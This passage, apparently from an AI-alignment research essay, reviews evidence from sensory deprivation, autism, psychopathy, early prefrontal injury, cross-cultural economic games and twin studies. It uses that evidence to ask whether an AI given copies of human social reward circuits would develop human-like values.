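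*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that children who learn language late also understand false beliefs late, even on tests that use as few words as possible, so misunderstanding the question doesn't fully explain the delay. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* describes brain scans of 12 children who first encountered American Sign Language up to seven years late. A brain region that normally comes to specialise in other people's thoughts was less specialised in these children than it was in native signers of the same age. Their responses resembled those of younger children with a similar amount of language experience.

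Deaf children who met at new schools in Nicaragua in the late 1970s and 1980s created a sign language. The first pupils had few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking, and later pupils developed more. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) gave fewer than 20 signers a false-belief test that required little language. The first pupils, now adults, mostly failed, while teenagers who had learned the richer language did much better. Over the next two years, some of the adults learned more signs for mental states, and their scores improved.

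These adults had decades of experience with other people, so watching and interacting had evidently not been enough. A related study, *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested deaf adults who had never had an established language and communicated through gestures they had invented. They could work out what another person could see, but the study concludes that seeing people interact did not teach them about false beliefs.

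One result goes against this pattern. In a study described in the review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, early signing did not predict how well deaf young adults understood sarcasm or double bluffs. But the study had serious flaws. The researchers kept participants who had failed basic comprehension questions, and the test was probably in writing, which would put some deaf people at a disadvantage.

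None of this shows that late signers care less about other people. Someone can be kind while misjudging what others believe, and a con artist can judge it very well without caring about them. Poor communication may harm children in other ways. Mason and colleagues cite research finding that, among children born deaf, anxiety mainly affects those who struggle to communicate with hearing relatives and peers.

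### Laura Bridgman and Helen Keller

Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, became deafblind at two, when scarlet fever took her sight and hearing and most of her smell and taste, leaving her with little but touch. Her family used simple signs with her, and at seven she went to a school in Boston, where Samuel Gridley Howe taught her English through raised letters and then finger spelling. He described her as affectionate and conscientious. But he was not a neutral witness, because he believed that children have an inborn moral sense and presented her to the public partly as proof of it.

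Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and began to learn language just before she turned seven, when Anne Sullivan came to teach her. In her autobiography, Keller recalls smashing a doll in a temper and feeling no regret. Later that day, she first understood that the letters Sullivan spelled into her hand were the names of things. She went back to the broken doll, tried to put it together, and cried. She writes that she had never felt repentance before.

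Keller also remembers that even before Sullivan came, she knew that her kicks hurt her nurse. She felt something like regret afterwards, but kept kicking her. The rest of the story would suggest that conscience depends on language, but she seems to have had the beginnings of sympathy already, though it did little to restrain her until someone could talk with her about what she had done. Keller wrote down these early childhood memories as a young adult, after years of education that may have shaped them.

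Neither woman was born deafblind, and both had time to form bonds with their families while they could still see and hear. They are also famous because their education succeeded, and we have no autobiographies from deafblind children whom nobody managed to teach.

### What the cases imply for a machine

On the evidence so far, losing one channel seems to matter less than losing early communication. The fairest comparison is between blind and deaf children, because they took the same kind of test. Blind children who hear language from birth pass perhaps a year or two late, or not late at all, whereas people without a full language may still fail as adults. The comparison doesn't extend to values, since no study has measured concern for others in the same way across all these conditions. Evidence from the Romanian orphanages is more relevant to values, and the children there also lacked contact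 with other people.

One interpretation is that human values are robust to changes in the body. Kim, Bridgman and the patients who feel no pain all formed recognisably human attachments, although their sensory experience differed enormously. The brain may need only some evidence, from any source, of how other people feel and respond. If so, an AI could come to care about people through cameras, microphones and conversation.

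The other interpretation is that these people lost very little. They kept a human brain, a heartbeat, hunger, tiredness and usually at least one devoted parent or teacher. Mason and colleagues use this to explain Kim's development. They argue that a baby can learn from touch, voice, gaze or movement that someone cares for it, and that the parent still has whatever sense the baby lacks, which helps the parent bond with the baby.

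Children who develop well without one route to a caregiver don't show that an AI could do without all of them. Suppose a child needs any two of five routes: sight, hearing, touch, movement and smell. Children missing any one route would all do well, but an AI with none of the five would fail. Bridgman and Kim are stronger evidence than most because each lacked several senses. But Bridgman, who lacked sight and hearing, still had touch, and Kim, who lacked touch, could still see and hear.

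The second interpretation fits the evidence better because it also explains why communication matters so much. If one sense can replace another only by letting a child communicate with other people, a child with good eyes and no shared language is worse off than a blind child who can talk. The first interpretation is still partly right, since designers probably don't have to reproduce any particular human sense.

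No human case can show what happens when every bodily channel is missing at once, because such a person could not communicate and probably could not survive. These cases also can't show what happens when the circuits behind the senses are missing. A woman without working pain fibres still has a brain that genes built to receive pain, and she can still suffer from grief. An AI would have only the circuits its engineers had understood well enough to build. It might also have channels that no child has, such as a continuous reading of a caregiver's pulse, but nobody knows whether these could replace a voice or a hug.

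## Autism, psychopathy and early brain injury as tests of altered social reward

Engineers who copied human social rewards would probably get some of them wrong, even if they found a substitute for the body. How much these errors would matter depends on how sensitive values are to the rewards that train them.

A defender of shard theory offered a thought experiment to suggest that human values are not very sensitive to changes in innate rewards. A woman meets a modified copy of herself who grew up with the innate rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. The copy loves spiders and has little interest in rabbits. The two would probably get along, and if they had to divide up a galaxy, they could agree to put rabbits in one part and spiders in another.

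The argument is aimed at the view that human values are one very complicated formula, which an AI must get exactly right or else ruin the future. According to shard theory, a person's values are more like a balance among many fairly simple circuits that favour different things. If one circuit is somewhat too strong, the balance shifts, but the others still have influence. A critic replied that values formed under similar conditions might lead to similar behaviour for a while, yet favour futures that are nearly worthless by each other's standards. People also shape the surroundings they learn from, so a small difference at the start could grow.

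The spider example is an easy case because both women still like to see their friends happy. If the rewards for a friend's smile and a friend's tears were swapped instead, the copy would want the people in her part of the galaxy to suffer, and the original could hardly accept that as a fair division.

The nearest real cases are people whose social rewards, or whose ability to learn from them, may differ from most people's.

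### Whether autistic people find company less rewarding

Autistic people communicate and socialise differently from most people, and many have intense interests and strong preferences for routine. Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues (2012), in *The Social Motivation Theory of Autism*, trace the social differences to reward. They divide social motivation into paying attention to people, enjoying their company, and working to keep their good opinion, and argue that all three are weaker in autism. On their theory, a child who is less drawn to people gets less practice with them and so finds them harder to understand.

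The evidence from Chevallier and colleagues is mostly about behaviour. Autistic children shown photographs of friends chatting looked more at the background than at the friends, and about half of autistic adults say they have no particular friends. In one study, children rated an experimenter's drawing, and the autistic children gave similar ratings whether or not the experimenter was present. But Chevallier and colleagues hold that attachment to parents and interest in romance are unaffected. If they are right, one social drive can be weak while related ones are intact, which would help anyone who wants to copy only some human drives. Weak concern for others' good opinion is also roughly what one would expect if Byrnes's approval reward were reduced.

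Brain scans give the theory only partial support. Baumeister, Moessnang and colleagues (2023), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in autism spectrum disorders*, scanned 212 autistic people and 181 others, aged 7 to 30. An arrow showed participants whether a reward was on offer, and they then had to press a button quickly when the screen flashed. A fast response earned a picture of a smiling woman in one version of the task and a picture of a two-euro or two-pound coin in the other. While they waited for the flash, the ventral striatum, a region that responds to expected reward, was less active in the autistic group. The difference appeared for coins as well as smiles, so the researchers concluded that it was not specifically social.

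*Evaluation of the Social Motivation Hypothesis of Autism* (2018) pooled 13 earlier studies, with 259 autistic people and 246 others. It reports group differences in standard deviations. If brain responses follow a bell curve, each difference corresponds to a share of autistic people whose response is above the comparison group's average. That share would be 50% if the groups were the same.

| Type of reward | Difference in the striatum and nearby regions | Autistic people above the comparison average |
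|---|---|---|
| Social | −0.25 | 40% |
| Non-social, such as money | −0.22 | 41% |
| Objects of intense interest | +0.42 | 66% |

The overlap is so large that nobody could tell from such a scan whether a person was autistic. The biggest difference, in special interests, is also the closest real counterpart to the swapped spiders. A person does not become dangerous by finding train timetables far more rewarding than most people do.

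However, a photograph of a smiling stranger is a weak social reward, and it can't react to the person looking at it. In Byrnes's theory, it would hardly engage approval reward. Unruh and Mosconi (2026), in *Reward processing differences in autism*, think the best support for the social theory comes from a study that used more personal pictures. Autistic participants responded less than others to familiar faces, but about as much as others to objects they had chosen as favourites. Other studies in the review found that autistic people learned more slowly from social rewards than from money. Unruh and Mosconi still describe the scanning results overall as largely inconsistent.

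Many autistic people reject the theory. Jaswal and Akhtar (2018), in *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*, argue that the theory treats behaviours such as avoiding eye contact and rarely pointing as signs of low social interest, although autistic people often say that they want company. Someone might look away from a face to concentrate on what the other person is saying. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* describes their further point that social motivation isn't located in one person, because how sociable someone seems depends on how others treat them. It adds that researchers have given autistic people oxytocin to try to make social contact more rewarding, with null or negative results in several studies.

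In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, described a related idea that he called the double empathy problem. He argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the failure is mutual, and that researchers have wrongly attributed it to the autistic person alone. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) tested this by having people pass a story along chains of eight. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. When Crompton's team repeated the study with 311 people, mixed chains did no worse than the others. So the evidence that autistic people communicate well with each other has held up better than the evidence that people have particular trouble communicating across groups.

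Autistic people's concern for others' opinions may also be stronger than it appears. Laura Hull and colleagues (2017) asked 92 autistic adults about "camouflaging", or hiding their autistic traits around other people. Many did it to fit in or make friends, and found it exhausting. This effort suggests that approval mattered to them. Chevallier and colleagues note that some autistic people approach others eagerly but in unusual ways, and ask whether their theory applies to this group.

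Autistic people therefore can't serve as examples of humans without social reward. At most, some of them get less reward from some kinds of social contact, or get it in different circumstances. The findings on morality in autism are still useful, because they show how concern for others turns out when it develops in an unusual way.

### Moral judgment and giving in autism

In 1996 the psychologist James Blair asked autistic children about two kinds of bad behaviour at school. Hitting another child is a moral transgression because it hurts someone, whereas talking in class only breaks a convention. Most children say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it but that hitting would still be wrong. The autistic children drew the same distinction, including those who failed false-belief tests such as the one with Sally's marble.

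Alan Leslie and colleagues (2006) tested whether autistic children had simply learned that anything that makes a child cry is bad. They used "cry baby" stories. In one kind, two children each have a cookie, and one of them cries because he wants the other's cookie too. Autistic children, like typical preschoolers, did not blame the other child for eating her own cookie, but they did condemn acts that actually wronged somebody.

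Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, were not convinced that autistic children reach their answers in the same way as other children. They argue that autistic children could give the usual answers by relying heavily on consequences and other outward facts, without considering what the wrongdoer intended. The cry baby stories rule out only the simplest version of this explanation, in which tears are the only consequence that matters.

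In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) asked 13 autistic adults and 15 others to judge stories in which people's intentions did not always match the consequences. In a story about an accident, for example, a woman might put white powder in a friend's coffee, believing it to be sugar, and the friend dies. The autistic adults had done as well as a comparison group on a false-belief task, and they judged deliberate harm, failed attempts at harm and harmless acts much as the others did. But they blamed people more for accidents. Their average permissibility rating for acts where no harm was intended was 4.59, compared with 5.54 from the others, and accidents accounted for the difference.

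The paper treats this as an impairment, though it also says that such stories have no correct answer. Someone who mistakes a white powder for sugar in an unfamiliar chemical factory arguably deserves some blame. Margoni and colleagues (2019) later gave autistic children a simpler task, and the children usually excused the person who did harm by accident and blamed the one who had tried to do harm. This suggests that they can take intentions into account when a story is less demanding. In any case, the autistic participants in Moran's study differed by taking harm more seriously. An AI with the same tendency would still care about the victims of careless people, though it might judge the careless people unfairly.

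Studies of giving test something closer to Byrnes's approval reward. Keise Izuma and colleagues (2011) asked people to make real donations to charity, either alone or with an observer in the room. Non-autistic people gave more when watched, while autistic people gave the same either way. Each group had only about ten people, but Eilidh Cage and colleagues (2013) found the same with 19 autistic and 20 other adults. In a second condition, the observer would receive the money and could later give some back. The autistic adults then gave more when watched, though the increase was smaller than in the other group. So they could think about their reputation, but may have been less inclined to expect anything from it.

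In *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Hu, Pereira and colleagues (2021) had participants choose, in public or in private, whether to lose money to support a good cause and whether to make money by letting a bad cause benefit. Autistic participants were much more likely than non-autistic participants to refuse to profit in this way. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to the choices and concluded that the autistic group weighed the bad consequences more heavily, as though following a rule never to serve a bad cause. They linked the behaviour to a less distinct pattern of activity in a brain region involved in thinking about other minds. NeuroClastic's *Autistic people care too much research says* objects that the researchers treated a refusal to profit from wrongdoing as a symptom.

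The objection has some force, because many people would hope for this behaviour in an AI. Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2022) make a similar complaint in *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, a study designed with autistic people. They write that autistic people's moral judgments resemble everyone else's, but that many researchers interpret subtle differences as deficits.

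Some differences that researchers once attributed to autism may be due to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions that is more common among autistic people. Patil, Melsbach and colleagues asked autistic adults whether they would personally harm someone to bring about a greater good (*Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, 2016). Their answers followed the normal pattern overall, but this concealed two opposite tendencies. Those with more autistic traits were less willing to do the harm, apparently because demanding social situations distressed them, while those with more alexithymia were more willing because they felt less concern for the victim.

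Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*, compared autistic and non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia and found that an autism diagnosis did not by itself predict what they judged acceptable. But *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults* reports that autistic adults chose the harmful but beneficial option more often than non-autistic adults and had weaker emotional reactions to the dilemmas. That study may have included more people with alexithymia, or its dilemmas may have differed in a relevant way.

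If alexithymia does reduce concern for victims, a similar fault in an AI would be more worrying than indifference to being watched. If Byrnes is right about how people read feelings, an AI with imprecise concepts of emotion could have a correct sympathy reward but seldom receive it.

### Psychopathy and the response to distress

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Blair proposed in 1995 that it begins with the lack of an inborn reaction to other people's distress. Many animals stop attacking when an opponent signals submission, and he suggested that human distress works similarly. When a toddler hits another child, the child's crying makes the toddler stop and feel bad. After enough such episodes, the thought of hitting someone becomes unpleasant. Blair called the inborn reaction the violence inhibition mechanism. It does much the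 same job as the negative half of Byrnes's sympathy reward, and a child born without it could be scolded many times and never come to find cruelty unpleasant in itself.

Blair tested the theory on ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic patients in British high-security hospitals. He predicted that the psychopathic patients would treat moral rules as conventions, and so judge hitting acceptable if the authorities allowed it. They did fail to distinguish the two, but they treated conventions as moral rules instead. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed.

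Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) changed the test to make this kind of faking harder. They told 109 prisoners how many of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to pick those out, so the prisoners could not just call every act wrong. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, though certain components of the score and intelligence did. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to claim that psychopathic people can't tell what is morally wrong.

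The test of knowledge therefore doesn't separate autistic from psychopathic people as neatly as it seemed to in the 1990s. Bodily reactions separate them better. Blair and colleagues (1997) showed pictures to 18 psychopathic and 18 other offenders and measured how much their palms sweated. The psychopathic group responded less than the other offenders to pictures of people in distress, but normally to threatening pictures, such as a pointed gun. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, a review of moral cognition, cites work by Blair and others in which autistic people's bodily response to someone else's suffering was unimpaired.

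These findings suggest that an AI could pass every ethics exam and still be callous. The formula for Byrnes's circuit also implies that the fault could be narrow. If the circuit registered other people's delight correctly but hardly registered their misery, the AI would still enjoy company and want to please its friends. Its developers might not notice a problem until helping someone required the AI to care about that person's suffering.

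The reaction may not be entirely absent in psychopathy. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned psychopathic offenders while they watched films of one hand stroking, hitting or rejecting another. Brain regions involved in feeling touch and emotion were less active in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films did, most of the difference disappeared. If the same could happen in an AI, testers would get a misleadingly good result by asking it to consider someone's feelings.

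Family life seems to affect how the traits develop. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 adopted children and their biological and adoptive mothers. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour showed more callous behaviour, even though most had little contact with those mothers. But this inherited risk had less effect when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. The children were only 27 months old, so it isn't known how many would have become callous adults. The study still complicates Yudkowsky's argument about kind parents, because a child's response to kindness can be weak rather than absent, and more kindness might then partly make up for the weak response.

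Most of this research is weakened by studying only people who already have the outcome. The standard psychopathy checklist includes callousness and lack of remorse, so a study of diagnosed people has selected them for lacking concern. It can show that they respond weakly to distress, but not that a weak response usually leads to callousness. Many kind people might respond just as weakly and never be studied. Rachael Bedford and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by starting with 213 babies. Those who tracked a moving face less, relative to a red ball, at five weeks had somewhat more callous traits at two and a half years. But toddlers who pay less attention to faces are also more likely to be diagnosed with autism, so low attention to faces can precede very different development.

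### Early injury to the prefrontal cortex

Early brain injury is a cleaner test than autism or psychopathy, because the injured children were presumably developing normally beforehand. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults whose prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, was damaged before they were 16 months old. One was run over by a vehicle, and the other had surgery to remove a tumour. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable middle-class homes with siblings who behaved normally. As teenagers and adults, they stole and lied, and seemed to feel no guilt. One of them, a woman, dangerously neglected her baby.

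People who suffer similar damage as adults often make terrible decisions too, but they can usually still explain what is right. Anderson's patients could not, and they reasoned about moral dilemmas mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, as young children do. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) later found the same difference in a larger but still small group. Patients injured in childhood were more likely than others to approve of harming someone for their own benefit, while patients injured as adults rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did.

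Adult injuries do affect some moral judgments. Moran and colleagues cite patients with damage in this region who judged the same kinds of stories as the study's autistic participants. The patients considered failed attempts at harm permissible, apparently because they understood that someone had meant to kill but felt nothing about it.

In Byrnes's scheme, the prefrontal cortex belongs to the learning subsystem, so these injuries disrupted the ability to learn from inborn rewards but left the reward circuits in place. The injured children presumably felt bad when they were scolded, but they never developed a lasting dislike of doing wrong. An engineer could therefore copy the reward function perfectly and still get a callous AI if its learning algorithm handled social rewards badly. The difference between early and late injuries suggests that values, once formed, survive some damage to the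 learning system that formed them. A designer might hope that an AI's values would likewise survive if its social rewards failed after training. But Anderson's report covers only two people, and a child who recovered well from such an injury would be less likely to appear in a specialist's case report.

### Which errors in a copy would matter most

People seem able to develop human values even when their interests are very unusual. They may also be able to do so with a somewhat weaker desire to be seen doing good, if that is what Izuma's and Cage's results reflect. A weak response to other people's distress, or a failure to learn from that distress, looks much more dangerous. An engineer with limited time should probably spend it on the distress response and worry less about matching human interests.

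This ordering is awkward for Byrnes, who relies on approval reward to keep sympathy from becoming ruthless. If autistic people had much less approval reward than others, his theory would predict that they would more often override their friends' wishes for the friends' own good. None of these studies tested that. He could also reply that pride can motivate people without an audience, since somebody who turns down dirty money in private may be living up to the imagined opinion of people they admire. A theory with a separate norm system would explain the refusal just as easily, and what engineers would have to build depends on which theory is right.

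Autism and psychopathy are also much more complex than single errors in a reward function. Autism involves many genes and often affects the senses, movement and language, so any moral difference could have several causes. A lack of difference could mean that several influences cancelled out, as they did in Patil's study. Study participants are not typical either. Moran's autistic participants had an average IQ of 120, and researchers have learned far less about the moral lives of autistic people who don't speak.

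All these people also grew up among other people. Autistic children have families who explain things to them, and some learn explicitly what others pick up without noticing. Psychopathic adults live under laws, and most have relatives and employers who react when they behave badly. If an AI had the same weakness in its rewards but no such people around it, its values could end up further from the human range than those of anyone in these studies. It could also have a weakness that no human has, since coding errors can produce defects that genetic errors cannot. For example, a misplaced minus sign in the code for P would produce an AI that liked people and wanted them to be miserable, and its designers would have no human patients with the same condition from whom to learn what to expect.

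## How far values differ between cultures that share the same drives

Differences between societies show how far upbringing can change the values of people with much the same drives. Those drives may not be identical everywhere, but the geneticist Richard Lewontin found in 1972 that about 85% of human genetic variation is between people in the same population, so the average genetic differences between populations are small. When societies differ greatly in what they value, upbringing is a more likely cause than genes.

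### Splitting money with a stranger

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another. If the second player accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if not, neither gets anything. University students in industrialised countries offer 40–45% on average, and they reject offers of 20% about half the time. If players cared only about money, they would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who expected this would offer as little as possible.

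In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (2005), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players were anonymous to each other and played for substantial sums. The table shows five of the societies.

| Society | How people live | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | Forest gardens, each family largely self-sufficient | 26% | 1 of 21 |
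| Hadza, Tanzania | Nomadic foraging in bands | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and small gardens | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché, Paraguay | Farming and foraging in bands | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting in large crews | 57% | No test with real offers |

Proposers rarely offered the smallest possible amount in any society. But the Machiguenga accepted almost every low offer, while the Hadza often rejected low offers. The Au sometimes rejected offers of more than half the money, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates a heavy obligation. When Joseph Henrich ran the Machiguenga version of the game with students in Los Angeles, their average offer was 48%. By comparison, multiplying the stakes by up to 25 changes students' offers by only one or two percentage points.

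Offers were higher in societies where making a living depended more on cooperation beyond the close family, and in societies with more trade and larger communities. Together these differences accounted for 47% of the variation in offers between societies. The evidence is rough, because Henrich and colleagues studied only 15 societies and ranked them partly by judgement. They also couldn't tell whether these differences caused the higher offers.

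A person's sex, age, education and relative wealth did not predict their offer once the researchers accounted for society. Yet differences between societies explained only about 12% of the variation among individual offers, so most of the variation was among people in the same society.

A low offer doesn't necessarily mean someone is selfish. Henrich later wrote that the games measure norms for cash dealings with strangers, not generosity to family or loyalty to friends. A Machiguenga man who keeps three-quarters of the money may be about to share it with his relatives. Chimpanzees come closer to the selfish player of economic theory, since they don't reject low offers in the ultimatum game. Humans seem to share an inherited concern with how others treat them, but they learn different rules from their societies about what they owe to strangers.

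### Punishing the generous

Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, compared 1,120 students in 16 cities. The students were similar in age and mostly middle class. They played in anonymous groups of four, and in each round everyone received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project earned 0.4 tokens for every member of the group. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens. If three gave everything and the fourth gave nothing, the fourth ended with 44 and the others with 24.

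The students played ten rounds like this and ten rounds in which they could also punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. In earlier experiments, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, people had punished those who gave little, and cooperation had risen.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
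|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat were slightly more generous than students in Boston. The large gap appeared only when students could punish each other. Students in every city punished people who gave less than they did, to a fairly similar degree. In some cities, they also punished people who gave as much as they did or more. The more common this was in a city, the less its students contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90).

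Revenge partly explains why students punished generous players. Those who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish generous members in the next, perhaps guessing that these members had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some students resented being shown up, or saw the strangers in their group as outsiders. Students punished generous players more harshly in countries where more people excuse tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. The economist Herbert Gintis linked low levels of this punishment to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China doesn't fit the pattern, since its students rarely punished generous players.

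One group of students can't represent a country, and a student from Athens might behave differently among friends. But the experiment shows that people can respond to the same rule in opposite ways. If Byrnes is right that approval reward makes people follow norms, its effect must depend on what they have learned punishment means. A student who takes a fine as a sign that others disapprove may feel ashamed and give more, while one who takes it as an attack may retaliate. An AI with the same approval reward could learn either response to correction.

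### Kinship and trust in strangers

*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) offers a historical explanation for some of these differences. In many farming societies, people have lived in clans and often married cousins. A child in such a society learns to be loyal to relatives and has less reason to trust strangers. In medieval Europe, the Western Church broke up these clans by banning marriage between relatives, at one point as distant as sixth cousins. The theory predicts that people whose ancestors lived under these rules for longer will be more individualistic and more trusting of strangers.

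The researchers compared countries on measures such as trust in foreigners, blood donation, and willingness to lie in court for a friend whose reckless driving had killed someone. Of 34 correlations between these measures and the intensity of kinship, 33 were in the predicted direction. For years, United Nations diplomats could also ignore New York parking tickets without penalty. According to *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), diplomats from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get tickets and less likely to pay them.

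The pattern also appeared among adult children of immigrants in Europe, who had grown up under European laws. Those whose parents came from places with intensive kinship tended to trust strangers less. This suggests families pass on some of the difference, but immigrants' children inherit their parents' genes as well as their customs. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge they can't firmly establish causes without a decisive natural experiment. The Church may also have found its rules easier to impose where kinship was already weakening.

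Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the researchers, stresses that close families have advantages, such as a financial safety net. The results therefore don't rank societies from bad to good. A person who lies in court for a friend may be acting from strong loyalty, while someone who refuses may feel more strongly about fairness to the victim. People in both kinds of society have both motives, and they learn which should take priority.

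### How Britain turned against slavery

A change within one country is better evidence about upbringing, because a population's genes change very little in two or three generations. In the mid-eighteenth century, British ships carried tens of thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic every year. Some Quakers and a few others objected, but most of the British public accepted or ignored the trade. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, with about 390,000 signatures. Parliament banned it in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire.

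Enslaved people had opposed their own enslavement all along, but free people's attitudes changed, and historians disagree about why. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery had become less useful to British capitalism, while Seymour Drescher later argued that the slave trade was still profitable when Britain abolished it. Uprisings by enslaved people, especially in Haiti and Jamaica, also made slavery harder to maintain. The new attitude had limits, since Parliament paid £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

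The campaigners appealed to feelings that their audience already had. They distributed a diagram of a slave ship with rows of people packed into its hold, which helped readers picture suffering they had not seen. On Byrnes's theory, this would have triggered the sympathy reward where it had not operated before, and approval reward would have strengthened the effect once respectable neighbours were signing petitions. People with the same drives had accepted slavery for generations. A designer therefore can't assume that an AI with human drives would care about everyone it affects, or would come to care before causing great harm.

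### What cultures have in common

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for moral rules that all societies share. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they derived seven kinds of behaviour that people should consider good everywhere:

- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours and avenging injuries
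- being brave
- respecting superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting property

They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from every part of the world. They found 962 cases in which one of these behaviours was described as morally good or bad, and in 961 of them the behaviour was described as good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where one anthropologist reported that people admired open theft as a display of dominance. Seven other passages showed that people there also valued respect for property.

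This is strong evidence against the claim that societies can treat almost anything as moral. It is weaker evidence that all seven rules are universal, because the records for each society mentioned only 4.4 of them on average. Fairness appeared least often, and the people classifying the passages initially agreed poorly about which ones concerned it. Two of the three classifiers had also co-written the study and knew what it predicted.

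An AI could follow all seven rules among other AIs and treat humans as outsiders, because some of the rules can favor one's own family or group. Curry and colleagues counted avenging a relative's death and taking the family's side in a dispute as helping relatives, and going to war to defend one's group as helping the group. Respecting property could mean not stealing from one's own group. The rules also conflict. Curry and colleagues recorded nine cases in which helping family conflicted with helping the group, and societies that share both duties can disagree about which comes first.

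Surveys also show a mixture of agreement and disagreement. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asks people to rate ten broad values, such as security, tradition, power and benevolence (caring for people one is close to). In 2001 he and Anat Bardi reported that people in most countries put benevolence at or near the top and power at or near the bottom. Ronald Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared data from dozens of countries and found that most values vary much more among people within a country than between countries.

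People may rate benevolence highly partly because it sounds good, and two societies that both value it can disagree widely about who should receive it. Countries can differ greatly on more specific questions. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had grown further apart, especially on tolerance of homosexuality, divorce and similar matters. Trade and mass communication were evidently not enough to make values converge.

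### What twin studies can and can't say

Some of the wide variation between people in one country may come from their genes, and twin studies try to measure how much. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose scores for trust in strangers have a correlation of 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins. The gap of 0.2 comes from half of the genetic variation, so researchers double it to get a heritability of 0.4, or 40%. They attribute another 0.1 to the home the twins share and the remaining 0.5 to separate experiences and measurement error.

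Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population, that comes from genetic differences among its members. Estimates from twin studies assume that, in ways that affect the trait, identical twins' upbringings are no more alike than fraternal twins' are. If they are more alike, the estimate is too high. The estimate can be too low if people tend to marry those with similar views, because fraternal twins then share more of the relevant genes than the method assumes.

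Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined twin studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that such results contradict shard theory, in which values grow out of a few crude inborn rewards. He notes that political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, while growing up in the same home usually makes people's values only slightly more alike. Heritability also often rises with age. For intelligence it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found an increase for helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven. Miller thinks heritability should fall with age if genes only set up simple rewards before birth and everything else came from experience.

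He also objects to Turner's argument that genes can't locate learned concepts. He says genes can build a spine without scanning a finished one, so they shouldn't need to scan a finished brain to give it values. But a spine grows in the same place in everybody, while Turner thinks the location of a learned concept varies from person to person.

Values can be heritable even if innate rewards are simple, as long as the strength of those rewards varies from person to person. Someone born with a stronger sympathy reward might become more likely to support generous welfare policies, though no gene contains the idea of welfare. The rise in heritability with age also fits this account if, as Byrnes thinks, people drift toward whatever suits their inborn rewards. Miller also cites evidence that genes affect wiring throughout the cortex, but this could change how well the cortex learns without putting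 any particular value there. So his evidence counts against a theory in which everyone has identical rewards, but it doesn't settle how much genes specify beyond the rewards. Miller is unsure whether shard theory could adapt to his criticisms.

We can also infer little from heritability about a mind whose upbringing was outside the range that researchers studied. Suppose each person's trust in strangers is the sum of a genetic part and a part from upbringing, each with a variance of 4 within any society. Researchers study two equally large societies with the same mix of genes but different average levels of trust.

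| Gap between the two societies' averages | Variance from genes | Variance from upbringing | Heritability across both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 points | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| 6 points | 4 | 13 | 24% |
| 20 points | 4 | 104 | 4% |

The genes have the same effect in every row. Heritability falls only because upbringing varies more. A researcher who studied just one of the societies would always have found a heritability of 50%, and could not have told from that figure that the other society was 20 points away.

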